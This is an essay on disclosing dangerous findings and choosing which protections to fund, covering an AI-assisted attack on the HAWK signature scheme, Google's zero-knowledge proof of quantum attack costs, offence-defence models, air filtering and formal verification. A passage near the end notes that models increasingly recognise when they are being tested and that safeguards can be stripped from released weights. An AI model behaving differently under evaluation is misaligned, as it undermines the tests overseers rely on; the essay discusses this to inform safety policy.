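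Researchers who stay silent can change their minds later, which they can't do once they publish. But waiting is harmful if attackers already know about the danger, and researchers usually can't tell whether they do. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria published their reasoning, while the team that redesigned toxic proteins chose managed access for its sensitive data.

### HAWK as an easy case

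Warning defenders about the attack on HAWK, the signature scheme that Claude Mythos Preview helped to break, carried almost no risk of helping attackers. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026 and sent the research in advance to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the full attack and announced it on the standards process's public mailing list. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells security assessments, the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours later. NIST now lists the scheme as withdrawn.

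Each part of the rule favoured publishing. Nobody was using HAWK, so u was close to zero. The standards process could remove the danger completely by dropping the scheme, so f was close to one. q was also high. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had already shown that anyone who found a certain hidden symmetry in the scheme could halve its security, so any reader knew where to look. A separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route, according to PostQuantum's *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). The team's result was weaker, but Qtonic Quantum dates the draft to 17 July, eleven days before Anthropic's announcement.

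The designers could have saved HAWK by doubling the size of its keys, but that would have made it too inefficient to compete. Abandoning it caused little disruption because no bank or government had built anything on it. This is a good reason to search for flaws in a design before people adopt it, when whoever finds them can publish everything.

### A proof without the details

Google faced a harder version of the same problem in March 2026. Its researchers had greatly reduced the computing resources a future quantum computer would need to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies and many other systems. No existing machine could run the attack, but replacing the cryptography will take years. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) explain that the company wanted to warn people without giving attackers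 a guide. It also worried that an unsupported claim could damage confidence in a currency even if it was false.

The company therefore published its resource estimates for the attack with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing why. Similarly, a person can prove that she has the key to a locked room by fetching something from it, without showing anyone the key. Defenders learned how large a quantum computer the attack would need, but not how to carry it out.

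Google's method stayed secret for 63 days. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, then described a method that needed about 1.5 per cent more quantum bits than Google's and between 6.5 and 10 per cent fewer of the most demanding operations. He published all of it so that others could reproduce the result. Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, congratulated him the same day. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, admits that the team had published the key idea in an earlier paper on another subject and had not expected the secret to last the year.

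Gidney gives three reasons why such proofs would fail even without that slip. Refusing to share a solution draws attention to the problem, which in a field this small could easily multiply the number of people working on it by a hundred. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals and governments also learn from the proof exactly whom to threaten for the details. He concludes that researchers should "just publish openly".

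His first two reasons are real examples of attention and idea hazards, but his conclusion may be too broad. Two months of secrecy achieved little against a machine that is probably years away, but it could be enough time to fix an ordinary software flaw, since maintainers in Project Glasswing took two weeks on average to repair a serious one. Unlike silence, the proof also gave defenders the numbers they needed for planning on the first day.

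### The argument for openness

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In April 2026, before anyone had matched Google's result, the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof for a method that supposedly needed none of the most demanding operations, where Google's versions needed more than two million. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that Google's checking program accepted the forgery, which nobody could have told from a real proof. PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that Google repaired the program and that its scientific claims held up. But for several weeks, outsiders who relied on the proof had less assurance than they thought. They could find the error only because Google had published the checking program, and they could not check the method itself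 for errors until Schrottenloher published his.

The attack on HAWK was much easier to check, because anyone could read it. According to Qtonic Quantum, a cryptographer independently confirmed it within about five hours. Participants on the mailing list were already worried that AI would produce more claimed attacks than people could verify, and some wanted each claim to come with a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a weakened target. Such a demonstration can show that a flaw is real without endangering anyone, but only if a harmless target exists.

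Openness also helps defenders prepare. Gidney had published similar improvements before because people can't make informed decisions about defence without knowing the resources an attack would take. A company that thinks an attack is 20 years away will replace its cryptography on a very different schedule from one that thinks it might be five. This is a stronger reason to publish estimates and warnings than to publish methods, and it is weakest where defenders have no remedy to prepare.

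Anthropic asks what researchers should do if a model finds a serious flaw in cryptography already in use, and leaves the question open. Coordinated disclosure works for software because a few developers can write the repair. Replacing a widely used cipher would take thousands of organisations years, and many of them don't know where they use it. Nobody could brief them all in secret, so a public warning would have to come long before most of them were safe. That warning would start a race between those replacing the cipher and those trying to work out the attack, which took one researcher only two months in Google's case.

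## Which protections to work on first

Researchers deciding whether to publish already have a finding. Funders choose earlier, when they decide which protections anyone will look for. If the symmetry claim is even partly true, some of those searches will also reveal cheap ways to do harm, so a funder has to subtract the risk a measure adds from the risk it removes:

net value = R − (a + b + c)

R is the risk the measure removes, a is the risk from making the discovery (such as a laboratory accident), b is the risk from publishing it, and c is the risk that someone misuses the finished tool. Suppose a funder can afford one of two $10 million programmes. These invented figures give changes in the chance of catastrophe over ten years, in chances per million:

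| | Finding and repairing flaws | Installing air filters |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed | 30 | 12 |
| Risk added by discovery | 4 | 0 |
| Risk added by publication | 12 | 0 |
| Risk added by misuse | 6 | 0 |
| Net value | 8 | 12 |

The repairs remove more than twice as much risk, but the filters have the higher net value. If the researchers withhold the details until most people have installed the repairs, the risk from publication might fall from 12 to 2. The repairs would then have a net value of 18 and rank first again.

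If a small actor could use a flaw cheaply, repairing it is worth more and revealing it is more dangerous, so R and b both rise. Believing the symmetry claim is therefore a reason to spend more on handling the findings carefully, not a reason to avoid hole-closing measures.

A funder choosing among whole fields faces the same problem. Kokotajlo and Oprea, who argued that well-meant projects have a heavy tail of harm, point out that a class of projects can do net harm even if almost every project in it does good. If 99 projects each remove one unit of risk and the hundredth adds 150, the class adds 51 units. They reject judging a class by its best project.

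### Changing the order of inventions

In 2002 Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. This strategy doesn't require anyone to stop an invention forever. The paper *Differential technological development* quotes his later conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability unless research effectively stops, but explains that the order in which they obtain them can still matter. A vaccine that arrives a year before a new disease can save many more people than one that arrives a year after.

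*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) compares the approach with limiting climate change by speeding up low-emission technology. It distinguishes defensive, safety and substitute technologies. A vaccine is defensive, better containment makes a risky laboratory safer, and a chemical method of making mirror molecules could be a substitute for mirror bacteria. The approach requires people to foresee a technology's effects and change when it arrives, which the researchers think is sometimes possible. They present the approach as one way to find options, which people should then weigh more broadly. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, 2024) keeps the argument but renames the approach.

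Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, supports a more political version called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wants people to build technologies that favour defence without giving more power to central authorities. Spreading technology widely without favouring defence leaves people exposed to catastrophe, or to a ruler who offers protection from it. If people rely on a central authority for defence, that authority may itself be the source of the danger. He also opposes a general slowdown, because growth has done enormous good and anyone who cheated would get ahead.

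The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who expect AI to surpass humans within about six years, which would leave too little time to build all these defences. He replies that, if legal liability proved insufficient, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. For example, industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week. This makes it hard to keep the chips running improperly but easier to stop them, since an attacker would only have to block one signature. If each body independently had a 5 per cent chance of failing to sign, the chips would stop about 14 per cent of the time.

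Critics of both ideas doubt that people can tell which technologies are defensive. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that has one may be more willing to strike first. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives this example and notes that in 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening, partly because it could help defend against dangerous nanotechnology. Few people would now call work on superintelligence defensive. The objection is much weaker for familiar technologies, and Nielsen accepts that safer aircraft and fire-resistant building materials clearly reduce risk. Funders can partly avoid the problem by preferring measures whose effects are already well understood.

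Defence is also hard to fund. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) criticises d/acc for not explaining how to make safety more profitable, although markets have long supplied too little of it. The makers of Covid-19 vaccines, for instance, captured almost none of the value they created. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* adds that d/acc depends on people continuing to admire those who build defensive technology, perhaps for centuries, but incentives often shape what people admire. Both problems are good reasons to spend public or charitable money on defences that can't earn companies a return.

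Shifting the balance only partway towards defence may also make things worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with little spending on arms. They do worst when attackers have an intermediate advantage, because deterrence requires heavy spending and any wars are large. A very large advantage for attackers makes war likely, but the wars are shorter and less costly. This result concerns arms races between states and applies much less to a small actor, who doesn't negotiate or keep an army in reserve.

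### When both sides invest more

Many new tools help both attackers and defenders, so a funder also needs to know what happens when both sides get better at searching. In simple models of invasions and of attacks on software, Garfinkel and Dafoe found that growing investment by both sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

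A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. An attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed, so

chance that the attacker has a usable flaw = 1 − (1 − p × (1 − p))^10

If p is 1 per cent, the chance is about 9 per cent, because the attacker rarely finds anything. It rises to 61 per cent when p is 10 per cent and to 94 per cent when p is 50 per cent. It then falls to 61 per cent when p is 90 per cent and to 9 per cent when p is 99 per cent, because by then both the attacker and the defender find nearly every flaw.

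This is a reason for caution about tools that both sides will use, especially in a field where neither has searched much. Giving defenders such a tool may do little good unless they also get enough money to search thoroughly and repair what they find. The caution doesn't extend to paying for improvements that only defenders get, because those always lower the attacker's chance of success.

Defenders may never reach the safe end of the curve. The calculation assumes a fixed number of flaws, but Murphy and Stone (2025) note in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that new features, changes by suppliers and even security fixes can introduce new ones. Defenders can eventually find and fix all the flaws in a program that seldom changes, but they have to keep searching one that changes every week.

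### Does the balance change much?

If Maxwell Tabarrok is right that the offence-defence balance rarely changes, funders have less reason to worry about cheap routes to catastrophe. He cites the long record of war deaths, and notes that computing has become roughly ten million times cheaper since the 1970s without cyberattacks overwhelming the internet. He thinks this is because attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader must hold the land it takes, and a hacker needs good security too, so anyone who invents a better attack has a reason to invent a defence against it.

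*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that a temporary advantage can be enough, since a conquered people gains nothing if its conqueror later has to defend itself. The essay also questions whether every attacker needs a defence. For example, an AI that made the air unbreathable would threaten people far more than it would threaten machines that no longer needed human labour. The people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual would not need a defence either, because they would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

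The two sides also interpret the war record differently. According to the essay, wars killing more than 100 people per 100,000 worldwide don't appear in the record before 1600 but have occurred several times a century since, which may mean that weapons are becoming more destructive. A reader replied that older wars were just as terrible locally. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 per cent of the population but barely affected the world total, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once. This is a fair objection to using the graph as evidence about weapons, but it gives little reason to worry less about a global catastrophe.

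Tabarrok's evidence from computing has a similar weakness. People put valuable things online only when they expect to defend them successfully. If attacks had become much easier, banks might have stayed offline, and the share of online wealth stolen could have been much the same. The record is a reason to doubt that technology steadily favours attackers, but it can't rule out a brief and very damaging swing in their favour. General barriers are attractive because they work even though nobody knows which technology might cause such a swing.

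### Cleaner air, masks and proofs

The evidence that cleaner air prevents infection is encouraging but incomplete. In late 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention surveyed 169 elementary schools in Georgia. Covid-19 rates were 39 per cent lower in schools that had improved their ventilation, and 48 per cent lower in those that combined more fresh air with filters. But the schools may have differed in other ways. A small randomised trial of air purifiers in Australian care homes, published in 2024, found no clear overall reduction in respiratory infections.

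Anyone can build a portable air filter from a household fan and a few furnace filters for under $100. How much these filters would reduce transmission in a pandemic depends on where people catch the disease. Suppose half of all infections happen in rooms that could have filters, and filters prevent 60 per cent of those. Total transmission then falls by 30 per cent. If each infected person would otherwise infect 1.3 others, that reduction brings the average down to 0.91 and the outbreak shrinks. If each would otherwise infect three others, the average falls only to 2.1, and people need other protection as well.

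Protective equipment could provide some of it. The best large test of masks took place in 600 villages in Bangladesh in 2020 and 2021. Researchers gave out free masks and encouraged people to wear them. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 per cent, and symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9 per cent. The effect was modest, but most people still didn't wear masks properly, and the masks were cloth or surgical. N95 respirators must filter at least 95 per cent of test particles, and some designs are reusable. If a reusable one costs $40, a stockpile for ten million essential workers would cost $400 million. A small team could invent a better respirator, but buying that many would take a government.

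Filters and respirators give an attacker almost nothing to misuse, and they also work against natural and accidental outbreaks. Filters reduce ordinary winter illness too, so they can be worth buying even if nobody ever tries to start a pandemic. Buterin imagines a city in 2042 that combines heavy air filtering with masks and home isolation to stop a disease that could have been five times worse than Covid-19, so no single measure has to stop it alone.

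Formal verification, the nearest equivalent in software, proves mathematically that a program has a particular property on every input the proof covers, whereas testing checks only some inputs. It used to take a great deal of labor. Verifying the core of one small operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that it and its partner Theorem had Claude write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. One set of proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size.

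Such a proof removes a whole class of flaws, including ones nobody has found, so it can move a defender to the safe end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve for that class. But it protects only against the flaws it covers. A proof that XZ Utils had no memory errors would not have ruled out the backdoor, which was deliberate. Writing proofs can also reveal flaws, and Claude had to repair bugs in some of the libraries first. This work therefore carries the same disclosure risks as any other search for flaws.

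### Protections that nobody installs

A formally verified software library protects only the people who use the verified version. Murphy and Stone describe "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year. If attackers have little to gain from a small company, its managers can reasonably decide to spend money on something other than security.

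AI weakens that reasoning by making attacks cheaper. Suppose attacking a small firm would bring in $500 but require $2,000 of skilled labour, so the firm is safe even with poor security. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the attack makes a profit of $400, and so does each attack on thousands of similar firms. Murphy and Stone expect many organisations to improve their defences only after serious losses. This is plausible, but the lower cost doesn't determine how many attacks will succeed, because defenders can also automate some of their work.

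*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviews the arguments and finds no single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. It lists 44 ways AI could change cyber conflict, some helping each side. Large companies, unlike small ones, can employ people to watch their networks day and night. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that attackers often need less coordination than defenders, who may have to protect many connected systems at once. A breakthrough in defence may therefore help a leading technology company years before it helps a local clinic.

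When ranking protections, a funder should multiply how well each one works by the share of people who will have it in time. If attacks fall evenly across firms, a repair that blocks 95 per cent of attacks but is installed promptly by only 32 per cent of firms prevents about 30 per cent of all attacks. A protection that blocks only 60 per cent prevents 54 per cent if a cloud company switches it on for 90 per cent of firms. Grants for automatic updates, or for engineers who replace old systems, can therefore do more good than funding another discovery.

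Law could also give the owners of equipment a reason to fix weaknesses that mainly endanger other people. Buterin suggests making owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Unless small firms also had to carry insurance, liability would motivate them less, because they could go bankrupt long before paying for the damage.

### Searching for harmful routes on purpose

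The hardest choice for a funder is whether to pay people to search for harmful routes so that others can close them. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue for research into downside risks because stopping a disastrous project does enormous good, but their argument mainly concerns projects that someone is already carrying out or considering. Looking for routes that nobody has thought of is riskier, because the searcher may become the first person who knows how to cause the harm.

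Nielsen gives the main reason against searching for cheap routes to catastrophe. He worries about "recipes for ruin", undiscovered technologies that would be trivial to make and could threaten civilisation. Building defences seems sensible to him if no such recipes exist, but he thinks ignorance may be the only workable protection if some do. A successful search would end that ignorance, and the researchers couldn't unlearn what they found.

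The rule for publishing a danger can also help decide whether to search for one. The search is worthwhile if q × f is greater than (1 − q) × u. As before, q is the chance that attackers would find the route anyway and f is the share of the harm that defenders could prevent, but u is now the chance that the finding leaks or that someone on the team misuses it. For a software flaw with q at 0.3, f at 0.8 and u at 0.05, the search prevents 0.24 units of harm and adds 0.035. For a new biological danger with no remedy in sight, q might be 0.02 and f 0.1. With the same u, the search would prevent 0.002 units and add 0.049. These figures are invented, but they show why searching for dangers could be reckless in biology even though it is routine in software.

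The case for searching is therefore good when a repair is possible, the team can keep a secret and others are close to the same discovery. If others are very close, a leak adds less harm, but defenders have less time to use the warning. If no repair is possible, finding the danger first helps little unless the warning lets governments restrict a necessary material or prepare for the damage. If nobody else is close, even a careful team's search may do more harm than good.

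The team has to estimate all this before it knows what it will find. A funder can judge a field by its record. Developers can repair most software flaws, for example, but a search might still uncover one they can't. Before starting, the team can agree on who will receive the results, which kinds of finding would make it stop, and who has the authority to stop it. Pausing at an early warning sign is much more useful than pausing after somebody has worked out the whole route to catastrophe.

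Testing AI models before release meets the conditions unusually well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Each company controlled its unreleased model and could restrict it, while competitors were building similar ones. Tests may miss something, since models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Testing is also much less useful if the company later publishes the weights, because users can often remove the safeguards.

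Researchers can sometimes reduce the risk by testing a barrier without looking for a complete route to catastrophe. The group that ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus found that most companies would ship them, without trying to make the virus or find a new one. DNA companies could use that result alone to improve their screening. The test carried some risk because it revealed to attackers that the barrier was weak, but it did not reveal the later steps in making the virus.
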